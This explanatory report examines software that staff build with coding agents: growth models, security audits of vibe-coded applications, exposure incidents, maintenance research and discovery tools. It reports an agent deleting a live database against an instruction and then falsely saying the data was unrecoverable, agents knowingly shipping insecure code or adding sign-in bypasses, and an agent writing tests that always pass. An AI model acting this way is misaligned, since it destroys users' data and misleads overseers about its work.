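- A survey by ManageEngine, which sells IT-management software, found that 59% of IT decision-makers had approved code assistants for employees, according to Help Net Security's *Employees are quietly bringing AI to work and leaving security behind*. Approval makes building possible, but many of those employees may be programmers.
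- Software development accounts for 67% of the tools in the analysis of tools for agents, and for 90% of MCP server downloads. Some people in other fields are clearly using them, though much less.

Agent-built software is therefore well established among developers, but its spread among analysts, marketers and managers is plausible and hasn't been measured. A company can't use a survey of programmers to estimate how much software its other employees have built with agents. It would have to ask them or search its systems for the software.

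### The case for welcoming what employees build

Andy Fanning, who runs the healthcare company Optura, told IT Brew that shadow technology "at its core is an unmet need". On this view, IT can learn what staff need from the unapproved tools they use. The refund tracker, for example, shows that the payments system lacks a report that three departments want, which central IT might not have learned from meetings. ManageEngine's director of AI research also urges IT leaders to treat shadow AI as a sign of genuine business needs. Some of the Australian organizations already use their monitoring to decide which AI services to offer.

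Employees also know things that a central team doesn't. The analyst knows that a refund to a closed bank account counts as overdue sooner than the others, and she can tell an agent so in one sentence. A central developer would first have to learn of the exception. Official processes can also be very slow. One Australian interviewee worked with five-year planning cycles, far too long for a tool that someone needs this month.

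Many small tools would never justify a formal project. If the tracker saves the analyst two hours every Monday, it saves about 100 hours a year. A central project that needed 300 hours of meetings, programming and testing would take three years to save the time spent on it. With an agent, she can build the tracker in an afternoon. Her calculation leaves out the hours that other people may later spend checking or repairing it, but the tracker might still save much more time than it takes.

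Openness also helps an organization find out what staff have built, because people who expect trouble keep their tools to themselves. The Australian builders came forward once they wanted colleagues to use what they had made. An organization could ask what data and systems a tool uses when someone wants to share it. According to TechTarget, one health system doesn't penalize shadow AI and instead provides good tools promptly and tells staff about them.

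The strongest objection to welcoming more home-made software is that IT teams may be unable to review it all. In ManageEngine's survey, 85% of IT decision-makers said that employees adopt AI tools faster than their teams can assess them. More home-made software would add to that backlog, and welcoming it would achieve little if nobody had time to review what people built. Whether the volume stays manageable depends on how quickly new tools appear and old ones disappear.

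### How agent-built software could multiply

Canale and Soulis turn this question into a simple model of the number of artifacts, the unapproved software that agents leave behind. Each month, people who use unapproved agents create new artifacts, and the organization retires a fixed share of existing ones. Artifacts that people abandon also count as retired.

Suppose each user creates 0.5 artifacts a month and 5% of the stock disappears each month. The stock grows until the number disappearing equals the number created, which happens at 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 10 artifacts per user. Without self-copying, the stock always settles at the number created each month divided by the share that disappears each month.

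The result changes if some artifacts are agents that create more artifacts. If *φ* is the agentic share of the stock and *σ* is the number of new artifacts that each agentic one creates in a month, the existing stock adds *σφ* to itself every month for each artifact in it. For example, if a fifth of all artifacts are agentic and each creates a new one every two months, *σφ* is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.10. The full equation is

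X(t+1) = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) X(t) + *ρ*A(t)

where X is the stock, *δ* is the retirement rate, A is the number of people using unapproved agents and *ρ* is the number of artifacts each of them creates a month. If *σφ* is smaller than *δ*, the stock settles at *ρ*A ÷ (*δ* − *σφ*). If *σφ* is larger, the existing artifacts produce new ones faster than the organization retires them, and the stock grows without limit.

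With reproduction at 0.10 and retirement at 0.05, the number in front of X(t) is 1.05, so the stock eventually grows 5% a month and doubles about every 14 months. Raising retirement to 0.15 lowers that number to 0.95, and the stock settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or 10 per employee. The table assumes that the stock starts at zero and that every employee uses an unapproved agent from the first month. In Canale and Soulis's model, adoption builds up gradually, so their curves rise more slowly at first.

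| Time | Artifacts per employee, 5% retired a month | Artifacts per employee, 15% retired a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.0 | 4.6 |
| 2 years | 22.3 | 7.1 |
| 3 years | 47.9 | 8.4 |
| 5 years | 176.8 | 9.5 |

The stock also settled at ten artifacts per employee with 5% retirement and no self-copying. Tripling the retirement rate therefore only offsets the self-copying. Canale and Soulis note that this is still ten times the level in their model before agents. A company of 200 people would have 2,000 artifacts and would need to retire 300 every month. Employees would create 100 of the monthly replacements, and other artifacts would create 200.

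A retirement rate just above the threshold wouldn't help much either. If the company retired 11% a month instead of 15%, the stock would settle at 50 per employee.

In the model, approved alternatives also have a limited effect. If they halved the number of people using unapproved agents, a stock that was going to settle would settle at half the size. But the number of users doesn't affect the threshold, so a stock that was growing 5% a month would eventually return to that rate from a lower level. To get below the threshold, an organization has to retire more automations, restrict what agents can create, or allow fewer automations that are themselves agents. The model leaves out software built by approved agents, such as the refund tracker, so a company could improve every number in it while the total amount of software nobody oversees grew.

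Canale and Soulis chose all these values to illustrate the different outcomes, and they don't claim that any organization is above the threshold. They know of no measurement of *σ*, the rate at which agentic artifacts create others without a person involved. The rise in tools that take actions shows that agents are doing more, but not that the artifacts they build are creating others.

Unlimited growth also follows from the form of the equation, as they acknowledge. A real company would run out of computing budget or useful tasks long before every employee had 177 artifacts. The share of artifacts retired is also unlikely to stay fixed. A team that can retire 20 tools a month retires 20% of a stock of 100 but only 2% of a stock of 1,000, so a growing stock could push a company over the threshold even if its agents' behavior didn't change.

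How people count agentic artifacts could also distort the result. An automation that only asks a model to label complaints creates no further software. If people include such automations in *φ* but take *σ* from fully fledged coding agents, they will greatly overestimate the reproduction rate.

The model is most useful for deciding what a company should count. Canale and Soulis built a detector partly for this purpose, but even a sample of 50 agent-written tools would help. A company could find out whether a person asked for each tool, then check a few months later which were gone and which had produced others. If most resemble the refund tracker, reproduction is close to zero, and the size of the stock depends on how many tools people build and how long they keep them.

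## Security failures in agent-built applications

Whether a tool like the refund tracker exposes customers' details depends largely on how well agents write the code that controls who can see and change what. Earlier research mostly tested agents on short pieces of code or changes to existing software. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026) examined whole applications that agents had written almost entirely by themselves. Vibe coding means describing an application in ordinary language and leaving an agent to design and write it.

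### How the researchers chose and audited 200 applications

Vibe-coded projects on GitHub aren't labeled as such, so Deng and colleagues searched for traces of two popular tools. Claude Code leaves a settings folder with a recognizable name. Lovable, a website that builds applications from written descriptions, puts its name in the hidden part of each page. The search found 74,800 projects. The researchers removed tutorials, very small or very large projects, and those with almost no documentation, which left 38,078. They then kept only the 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first saved change and at least 90% of later changes, and had written at least 90% of the lines of code.

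Almost all of these (8,695) were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. The researchers drew 200 at random because auditing all 984 would have taken too much computing and checking. Choosing live applications let them test whether a suspected flaw worked on the real site.

Two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, each audited every application twice, with different security instructions each time. The 800 audits produced 11,150 flaw reports, many of which described the same flaw in different words.

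| Stage | Suspected flaws remaining |
|---|---|
| Raw reports from the four audits of each application | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and keeping only flaws that AI had introduced | 2,125 |
| After an agent traced each flaw and tried to build a harmless test attack | 1,287 |
| After two researchers independently confirmed that an attacker could exploit it | 1,186 |

Only 56% of the 2,125 distinct candidates survived the last two checks. A company that runs an AI auditor and counts its warnings could therefore greatly overestimate how many flaws it has. To look for missed flaws, two outside security researchers audited 20 applications without seeing the list, and everything they found was already on it. With such a small sample, the method could still be missing up to about 15%.

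### Flaws in nine out of ten applications

The researchers confirmed at least one flaw in 182 of the 200 applications (91%). They rated 65.77% of the flaws critical or high, the top two of four severity levels. One application, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information and also had a flaw that would have given an attacker full control of its server.

The 91.0% figure applies to fairly large programs. The median application in the wider collection had 8,254 lines of code, far more than the refund tracker. Audited applications of up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.13 flaws, compared with 12.38 for those above 20,000 lines. But the smaller ones had more flaws per 1,000 lines, 0.85 against 0.22. At the higher rate, four 300-line tools would have about one flaw between them. This estimate is rough because the researchers excluded projects under 500 lines.

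The most common problem was broken access control, where a program doesn't properly check whether people are allowed to see or do what they ask. It accounted for 339 flaws and affected 64% of the applications. Injection, where a program treats text from a visitor as commands or as part of a web page, affected 54%. Authentication failures, where a program doesn't properly check who a visitor is, affected 51.5%.

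Suppose the analyst, whose access key allows payments, adds a button for paying refunds to her refund tracker. She asks the agent to show the button only to the finance team. She then borrows a warehouse colleague's account, sees no button and concludes that the restriction works.

But the button only sends a request to the server, such as "pay refund 1042". If the server checks that the sender has signed in, but not that they work in finance, a warehouse worker can send the same request without the button, using tools built into the browser. The worker could also change the number to 1043 and pay someone else. To prevent this, the server has to check before every payment that the sender is allowed to pay that refund. In the audit, 77% of the access-control flaws were in server code, which a builder who tests only the page never sees.

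### Eight ways the flaws arose

Two of the researchers read the code and history behind each flaw to work out how it arose. They identified eight failure modes, shown here with examples of how each could affect the refund tracker.

| Failure mode | Flaws | Possible example in the refund tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden security rules | 658 (55.5%) | The analyst doesn't mention permissions, so the server never checks them |
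| Demo-oriented design | 174 (14.7%) | The agent sets a fixed password so that she can try the page at once |
| Incomplete change propagation | 110 (9.3%) | The agent protects a new page but leaves an older export page open |
| Function-fix side effects | 100 (8.4%) | Signing in fails, so the agent adds a way around it |
| User-dependent security | 72 (6.1%) | The agent makes a backup of customer data and leaves it to her to keep the file private |
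| Forgotten obligations | 50 (4.2%) | A note in the code calls for a password check later, and nobody adds it |
| Hallucination | 13 (1.1%) | The code calls an encryption function that doesn't exist and carries on without it |
| Insecure instructions | 9 (0.8%) | She asks for the access key to go into the page in scrambled form |

Hidden security rules are requirements that an experienced programmer would take for granted but the user never mentioned. They account for so many flaws partly because the application looks the same without them. Some of the other failures were easy to see in the code. In one live application, the code that let people sign in with just a registered email address sat below a note to add password verification. In another, the agent protected a new group of functions with a key but left 11 older ones open.

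The researchers attribute 63.4% of the flaws to gaps in the agent's or the user's knowledge, 23.1% to design choices and repairs that favored a working result over a safe one, and 13.5% to agents losing track of earlier security requirements. These labels involve some judgment. The researchers could identify an insecure instruction only if the project still contained a record of it, so users may have asked for some of the flaws they attributed to hidden rules.

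Better knowledge would not prevent every flaw. The researchers had agents repeat the tasks that had produced 70 of the flaws, under several conditions, and the same or a similar flaw reappeared in 434 of 1,680 runs. In 90 of those 434 runs, the agent acknowledged the risk in its record but still delivered the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment. Such a warning would have been little help to the analyst if she didn't understand it. Some prompts and tools reduced the number of flaws, but none eliminated them.

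### What the audit leaves open

The study had no comparison group of applications written by people. Deng and colleagues cite figures from OWASP, a nonprofit that tracks web-security problems, in which broken access control affected only 3.74% of applications. They warn against comparing this directly with their own 64%, because the two projects covered different applications and looked for flaws in different ways. An equally thorough audit of 200 small sites built by people might also find flaws in most of them. The 91.0% is a good reason to check agent-built applications before relying on them, but it doesn't show that agents write less secure software than people do.

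All the applications had public code and came from projects with traces of two tools. The main findings were similar for both tools, which makes it less likely that one tool alone caused the results. But a company's private applications could be safer if they run behind its sign-in system, or more dangerous if they connect to its payments and customer records. The study didn't establish which applications were built for an employer, or whether any central IT department knew about them.

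### The applications Red Access found

In May 2026 the Israeli security firm Red Access reported finding company data in applications that anyone could open. Its team had been researching shadow AI for customers. Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify host applications on their own domains by default, so the team searched Google and Bing for those domains along with other terms, according to PPC Land (2026).

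Published accounts disagree about what the numbers mean. The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (2026), an article promoting the firm's report, gives the clearest breakdown:

- **More than 380,000** web assets were publicly accessible.
- **Roughly 5,000** of these looked corporate.
- **More than 2,000** of the corporate-looking ones held sensitive data.

Around 40% of some 5,000 vibe-coded applications exposed sensitive data, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* mistakenly describes all 5,000 as containing sensitive corporate data, as does an AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Coded Apps Leak Sensitive Data Due to Poor Security*. PPC Land describes the 5,000 as having essentially no security, whereas The Hacker News calls them corporate-looking.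 Both descriptions could be right if Red Access counted only corporate-looking applications that were also unprotected.

The 2,000 sensitive applications are about 0.5% of the 380,000 assets, but this isn't a failure rate, because many of the assets may be websites their owners meant to be public. The search also missed applications on companies' own domains, where the firm's chief executive, Dor Zvi, expects there are thousands more.

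Nobody has independently confirmed that all 2,000 applications contained real data, so the estimated scale of the exposure depends largely on the judgment of Red Access, a firm that has shadow AI customers. Axios verified several exposed applications, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information and another with a British cabinet supplier's customer-service conversations. WIRED could not be certain that the data it saw was as real or sensitive as it looked. Red Access says it contacted the apparent owners of a few dozen applications, who confirmed that their data had been exposed.

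The platforms that responded objected to the findings and to how Red Access had reported them. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said it was "expected behavior" that anyone could open a public application, and that users could make it private with one click. He also complained that Red Access had given the company only 24 hours and no list of affected users. Lovable said that the report it received contained no web addresses, and that configuring an application was ultimately its creator's responsibility. Base44's spokesperson accused Red Access of deliberately withholding the addresses and said that owners had chosen to make two of the applications public. Red Access disputed part of this and showed WIRED messages in which Base44 users thanked it for alerting them. Netlify did not respond.

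The complaint about addresses is fair, because a platform needs to know which application is involved before it can warn the owner or check the data. The defense of the settings is weaker, because some of the tools, the researchers told Axios, made applications public unless users changed the setting. Power Apps similarly left some lists open by default until 2021.

Zvi says that employees use such applications at work "without asking anyone". That is probably true of many of the 2,000, but an outside search can't show what a company's IT department approved. Red Access also found a couple's plans for a vacation in Belgium, a personal use that no IT department would oversee.

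### A database flaw at Lovable and a deletion at Replit

CVE-2025-48757, an official vulnerability record from 2025, describes a weakness in databases behind sites that Lovable generated. The databases relied on row-level security, a set of rules about which rows of a table each person may read or change. In the refund tracker, for example, a rule might let each customer see only the rows with her own customer number. The rules on the affected sites were inadequate, so a stranger could read users' data without signing in. Deng and colleagues note that the record rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10.

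The record of the Lovable flaw covers sites built with that product, whoever commissioned them, so it isn't evidence that the affected software lay outside IT oversight. A company could have approved Lovable, listed every site in its register and still had the flaw.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had told it to make no more changes without permission, but it ran commands that erased records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The agent wrongly reported that the data couldn't be restored, but Lemkin recovered it. Replit's CEO, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

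The application in this case wasn't hidden from anyone responsible for it, because Lemkin ran the business, did the work himself and wrote about it publicly. Restricting the agent to a test database would have prevented it from deleting the live one, but a better search for shadow IT would not have.

### The AI tool in the Binance theft

In October 2026 hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its internal AI tools. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes the company's account:

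- **June:** An engineer on the team responsible for Binance's wallets, which hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his work and colleagues.
- **September:** The attackers contacted a second engineer about a fake job. After several interviews he downloaded a coding test that contained malware.
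- **October 20:** They used his computer and the internal AI tool to take control of systems belonging to two wallet developers.
- **October 29:** They used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs transfers. Within four minutes they had taken 233.46 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP, and they then moved on to others.

Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, reports that the June engineer was looking for an AI coding tool when he clicked a malicious advertisement. He downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, which programmers use to install other software. The headline overstates the role of vibe coding, because someone looking for an ordinary developer tool could have made the same mistake, and the attackers still needed the fake job and the later stolen credentials. Ori Segal, who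 runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the new element and that no other step required a model.

It is doubtful that the tool was outside IT oversight. Press accounts describe it as internal but do not report who built or approved it, or whether an agent wrote it. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push*, co-chief executive Yi He said the company had loosened some permissions during its push to adopt AI. This makes a known tool with too much access more likely than a secret one, though she did not specify which permissions. The case is better evidence for limiting what internal tools can access than for searching for unapproved ones.

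### IBM's estimate of the added cost of a breach

The Ponemon Institute's latest annual study of data-breach costs, sponsored by IBM, covered 602 organizations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. The average breach cost $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). According to TechCentral.ie's *As data breaches grow costlier ungoverned AI creates new risks*, shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than twice the previous year's share, and the average cost of those breaches rose. But neither IBM's press release nor its summary, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026), gives a new estimate of how much shadow AI adds to the cost of a breach.

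The widely repeated figure of $670,000 comes from the 2025 edition. ITPro's *AI breaches aren’t just a scare story any more* says the figure applied to organizations with high levels of shadow AI. ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop* gives a lower figure from the same year, saying shadow AI incidents added $200,000 on average. A company that uses the larger number for every breach involving an unapproved tool would probably overestimate the cost.

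IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* states that shadow AI and poor governance are "driving up breach costs". A difference in average cost can't establish this, because organizations with a lot of shadow AI may, for example, be larger or slower to notice intruders than others.

Company size alone could produce the whole difference. Suppose a breach costs each of 100 large companies $5.2 million and each of 100 small ones $3.6 million, regardless of which AI tools their staff use. If 60 of the large companies and 20 of the small ones have a lot of shadow AI, the average breach costs $4.8 million at those 80 companies and $4.13 million at the other 120, a difference of about $670,000.

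Callahan's *Shadow AI Doubles to 43% of Breaches* links the record average breach cost in 2026 to the increase in shadow AI incidents. Even if each additional incident had cost an extra $670,000, an increase from 20% to 43% would have raised the average by only about $154,000, while the actual rise was $550,000, from $4.44 million. The two percentages may also not be comparable, since ITPro describes the 20% as a share of organizations and TechCentral.ie describes the 43% as a share of incidents.

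The study also includes only organizations that had a breach, so it can't show whether shadow AI makes one more likely. That would require following similar companies with different amounts of shadow AI, including some that never had a breach. Researchers would also need to count agent-built software separately. IBM's 2025 definition of shadow AI covers unapproved AI tools that workers download or use online. The company had approved the agent that built the refund tracker, so a breach through the tracker might not count as a shadow AI breach.

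## Who maintains software that an agent wrote

Maintenance debt is work that people postpone when they build software and that somebody has to do later to keep it useful. Programmers use the narrower term technical debt for shortcuts in code that make later changes more expensive. An internal tool can also go wrong while its code stays exactly as it was, so its maintenance debt includes several kinds of work:

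- working out what the code does and why, if nobody understands it
- updating outdated components, the packages of other people's code that most programs rely on
- adapting to changed interfaces, the agreed forms in which programs exchange data
- merging duplicate tools that different departments built for the same job
- checking whether a tool that calls a language model still behaves as before when the provider updates the model
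- finding an owner, without whom nobody is likely to do the rest

### The refund tracker's first year

Suppose the analyst builds the refund tracker in January. In March a colleague in the returns department, who has never heard of it, has an agent build another. His version counts a refund as overdue after 14 days instead of 10, so the two departments report different totals. In May the provider of the model that sorts complaints updates it. The new version puts complaints about parcels that arrived both late and broken under "late", so damage appears to fall although nothing has changed in the warehouse.

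The analyst leaves in June. Central IT closes her email account and wipes her laptop, which held the source code. The tracker keeps running because nobody else knows about the hosting account or the access key. In August a security researcher discloses a flaw in one of the tracker's components, and nobody installs the update.

From October, the payments provider stores the date of each new refund under a different name. The nightly job can't find the date, which causes an error. The agent wrote the job to skip any record with an error, so that one bad record wouldn't stop the whole run. As a result, new refunds no longer reach the page, and the list of overdue refunds gets shorter every week. Customer service takes this for good news, and finance copies a total that is too low into the accounts.

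Code that can hide failures like this is common. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automated checks on the code before and after 302,579 changes that AI tools made to 6,299 open-source projects. They found 484,366 new problems, and the most frequent (41,374 cases) was code that handled every kind of error the same way. Of the problems they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project.

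An agent could probably correct the name of the date field in minutes, but first somebody has to notice that the totals are wrong, trace the error to the tracker and get into a hosting account that belongs to a former employee.

### How long agent-written code lasts

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) measured upkeep in 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026 by following each line of code until someone changed or deleted it. At any given time, agent-written lines were 11% more likely to change than human-written ones, but the margin of error ran from 15% less likely to 45% more likely, so there was no clear difference overall.

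Agent-written lines were 49% more likely than human-written lines to need a correction, with a margin from 5% to 112%. The absolute gap was small. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written ones, or about 12 lines compared with 8 in a 300-line program.

*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested the idea that agent-written code is disposable, meaning that developers soon rewrite it. The study followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 accepted contributions to 215 projects for at least five months. When each contribution counted equally, agent-written lines were 17% less likely than human-written lines to change at any given time. When each line counted equally, a few very large contributions dominated the result and there was no significant difference. Bug fixes made up similar shares of the changes to agent-written and human-written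 code (35.6% and 32.5%).

In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same researchers ran 88 versions of the analysis to check how much such results depend on method. For Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, 15 of 22 versions showed its code changing sooner than human code when the researchers treated every line as independent. But one commit, or saved change, often alters many lines at once. After they accounted for this, only 3 of the 22 versions showed a difference, no more than chance would produce.

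Rahman and colleagues also found that Xia and Miller's result on repairs depends on how researchers decide which changes are repairs. Xia and Miller relied mainly on keywords and similar rules, with a language model for unclear cases. In Rahman and colleagues' tests, language models agreed with human judgments much better than keywords did. But Xia and Miller's own check of 100 commits showed very good agreement, so their finding may still be right. The evidence that agent-written code is not quickly rewritten is much firmer than the evidence that it gets extra repairs.

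Code that goes unchanged isn't necessarily good. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) reports that agent-created files change less often than human-created ones, but warns that people may rarely use them or may not understand them. Nobody changed the refund tracker's code after June, so it would look stable by this measure, but its totals were wrong from October.

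People still do much of the maintenance. They did about 83% of it on the agent-created files in that study, and made more than half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's projects.

### What happens as the code grows

Agents also affect how easily a whole project can change. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared changes over time in 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and 1,380 similar projects that had not. Most of the adopters started using Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025. The comparison removes trends that affected both groups, but the adopters may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't observe.

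Adopters made 55% more commits in the first month and 14.5% more in the second, and then the gain disappeared. Warnings from automated code checks rose by 30.3% and a score for how hard the code is to follow rose by 41.6%, and both stayed high. Code duplication did not change significantly.

Much of the increase came from more code. Once He and colleagues controlled for how fast each project was growing, the effect on warnings disappeared and the extra complexity shrank to about 9%. Agents have also improved since then, so these figures may overstate the problem today.

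Newer agents still find it hard to keep extending their own programs. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy et al., 2026) has an agent write a small program and then extend it as requirements are added one step at a time. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 steps in total, and the agent never sees the tests for its code. In 77% of runs, a growing share of the program's complexity was in functions that were already complicated. Asking agents for clean code improved their first versions but didn't slow the decline in quality.

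The best model in that paper passed every test, old and new, at 14.8% of the steps. On Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra now does so at 16.3%, or 32 steps, only three more than the paper's best model. The score is strict because a single mistake can cause a model to fail the current step and every later one. When only the main functions are tested, several recent models pass about 70% of the steps.

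In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. They had agents attempt each later change twice, once starting from the developers' earlier work and once from the agent's own. Across 1,996 pairs of attempts, the agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own work.

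The main cause was mistakes left over from earlier changes rather than messy code. In two-thirds of cases, the agent's own earlier code already failed tests for those changes. When that code passed them all and the next task still needed doing, the disadvantage disappeared. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026), however, suggests that the drawbacks of agent-written code compound as agents extend it. But if Pan and colleagues are right, whoever takes over the refund tracker needs a reliable set of tests more than tidier code.

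### What the builder takes with her

The analyst's exception for closed bank accounts may appear in the code only as a 3, the number of days before such a refund counts as overdue. Her successor can't tell whether the 3 is a company rule or a mistake. An agent can explain what the number does, but not why she wanted it unless she wrote the reason down.

*Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) defines cognitive debt as the gap between what people understand about their software and what they need to understand to work on it. Software engineers say they notice the gap when they have to change or explain code. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), the technical debt in AI-generated code often stays invisible until someone other than the person who wrote the prompts has to extend the code.

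Some older shadow systems were already vulnerable because they depended on one person. Keeping the analyst would solve only part of this problem for the refund tracker, because they could explain the three-day rule but not how the nightly job handles errors.

A randomized trial gives some reason for optimism. In *Echoes of AI*, Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) had developers add a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. They then randomly assigned the resulting code to new developers, who extended it without AI. Across both phases there were 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. The new developers who inherited AI-assisted code took about as long as those who inherited code written without AI, and their work was of similar quality.

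The trial is good evidence that AI assistance doesn't inevitably make code hard to take over. But it took place in late 2024, before coding agents became common, and most of the original builders were professionals who could judge what the assistant wrote, so it doesn't show how a new developer would manage with a tool whose builder couldn't read its code.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) describes problems that a successor might find. It covers a handful of prototypes that the researchers built themselves, with no comparison group, so it can show how problems arise but not how often. In one prototype, the agent made a second copy of the database access code, with slightly different names. Only one copy was in use, but the agent later wrote code that relied on the other, and parts of the program failed without any message.

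In another prototype, the sign-in tests always passed even though sign-in didn't work, because the agent had written the tests to use made-up responses. In a third case, an analysis page displayed its results incorrectly. Each time the team asked for a repair, the agent added hundreds of lines and the fault remained. A developer eventually read the code and found a simple mismatch between two parts of the program, which the analyst could not have done. Waseem and colleagues also note that AI-generated software often has no record of the prompts and model versions behind it, which would have been the best substitute for asking her.

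### From open-source projects to internal tools

The upkeep measurements come from public projects that are much better looked after than the refund tracker. Xia and Miller's projects had an average of 70 human contributors, and Rahman and colleagues excluded projects with fewer than two. Someone in such a project will probably notice a fault and repair it. At the mail-order company, few repairs could mean that nobody was looking for faults.

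He et al. suggest that companies might do better than open-source projects because they can require code review and employ people to test software. That is reasonable for a company's official products, but software that central IT doesn't know about gets neither. Xia and Miller compared the upkeep of agent-written code with that of human-written code. The ratio of agent to human upkeep was about 6% higher for every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of contributions that a project accepted without review. By that estimate, the ratio would be 75% higher in a project that reviewed nothing than in one that reviewed everything, with a margin of error from 1% to 204%. Projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways, so review may not explain the whole difference.

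A 300-line program like the tracker has less room for the tangled code that *SlopCodeBench* measures, and an agent can read all of it at once. The repair rates should therefore not be applied to internal tools without adjustment. But an ignored error or a meaningless test can do the same damage in any program, and it will probably last longer where nobody is responsible for finding it.

### Whether a small tool is disposable

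Some upkeep may not be worth doing. If an agent can write 300 lines in an afternoon, the company could have it write a new refund tracker when the payments interface changes instead of repairing the old one. Each step in *SlopCodeBench* costs about $1 to $8 with most of the leading models, far less than a programmer's time.

Agents can also do work that people tend to neglect. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that comments made up 7.6% of the typical contribution from Claude Code and 6.5% of the typical one from GitHub Copilot, while typical contributions from humans, Codex and Devin had none. In Liu and colleagues' data, AI tools removed slightly more signs of hard-to-maintain code than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Despite their difficulties, Waseem and colleagues consider vibe coding well suited to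 internal tools.

This argument is right for some tools. If an employee has an agent write a script that renames 400 product photographs, nobody needs the script once it has run, and documenting it would take longer than writing another one. The refund tracker was almost as easy to replace on its first evening, but within a month it had data, connections and users that would remain after its code was replaced.

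The database holds customers' names and a growing history of complaints. A new tracker has to read those records, or someone has to move them. If it uses a different model, its counts of late and damaged parcels may not match the old tracker's. It also needs its own access to the payments system, and someone has to cancel the old key and stop the old nightly job.

Meeting users' needs is probably the hardest part of replacing the software. Finance, for example, needs a monthly total that it can compare with last month's. The work would still need doing without the tracker, as with most of the shadow systems that Fürstenau and colleagues studied. A rewritten tracker could also omit the rule about closed bank accounts, and people might not notice until customers complained.

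The code would be much closer to disposable if the company kept a short description of what the tracker must do, including its exceptions, and a few dozen real refunds with the correct answers. Someone who understands refunds should choose those examples, because an agent may write tests that its own faulty code passes. The company could then have an agent write a new version whenever the payments interface changed, and somebody could check it the same day.

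## Finding agent-built software and keeping a register of it

Central IT at the mail-order company has no complete list of the software that staff have built with agents, but it can collect evidence from several places.

### What each kind of evidence shows

| Evidence | What it usually shows | What it would show about the refund tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Which sites company devices contact and how much data they send | Colleagues opening a page at the hosting service, but not the nightly job if it runs on the service's computers |
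| Installed-software lists | Products that came with an installer | The approved coding agent |
| Running processes | Programs active at the moment of a scan | The coding agent, if the analyst is using it |
| Access grants | Keys and permissions that let programs into a system | The key to the payments system, the account that created it and perhaps its last use |
| Cloud accounts | Databases, storage and programs in accounts that the company manages | Nothing, because the analyst opened her own account |
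| Code repositories | Code that staff keep in a shared place | Nothing, because the code is on her laptop |
| Hosting platforms | Applications, their addresses and their creators | The page and the database, if the service gives the company a list of accounts opened with its email addresses |
| Invoices | Services that somebody paid for | Nothing from the free hosting account, though the calls to the language model might appear on a bill |

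Access grants are probably the best place to start, because a program usually needs a key or similar permission to act on a company system. Central IT can ask whoever runs the payments system for a list of its keys, cross off those that belong to known software, and ask the people who created the remaining keys what they are for. Suppose one key belongs to the analyst, and a server at a hosting company uses it at 2 a.m. every day. That pattern suggests an automated job, and the record shows which system it touches and who can explain it.

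This search would miss a tool that works from exported files. If the analyst downloaded the refunds every Monday and uploaded them to her page, she would not need a key, and the payments system would record only an ordinary download. Network logs might show the upload. A company therefore needs at least two kinds of evidence, preferably ones that fail in different circumstances.

### Finding the agent and finding what it built

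Many products for discovering shadow AI look for agents rather than the software that agents write. Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, which protects company devices, has a preview feature that finds well-known agents on Windows computers, along with the MCP servers set up for them. It counts each combination of user, device and agent type as one agent. An employee who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one computer therefore has one entry in the inventory, whether the folders contain tools that whole departments use or abandoned experiments.

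Another preview feature gives administrators a page about shadow AI. In August 2026, the page covered seven agents and could block one of them, OpenClaw, according to Microsoft (2026). For each agent, administrators can see how many people and devices use it and when it was last used. With an additional network product, they can also see how much data it sends. Even then, they cannot see what anyone has made with it.

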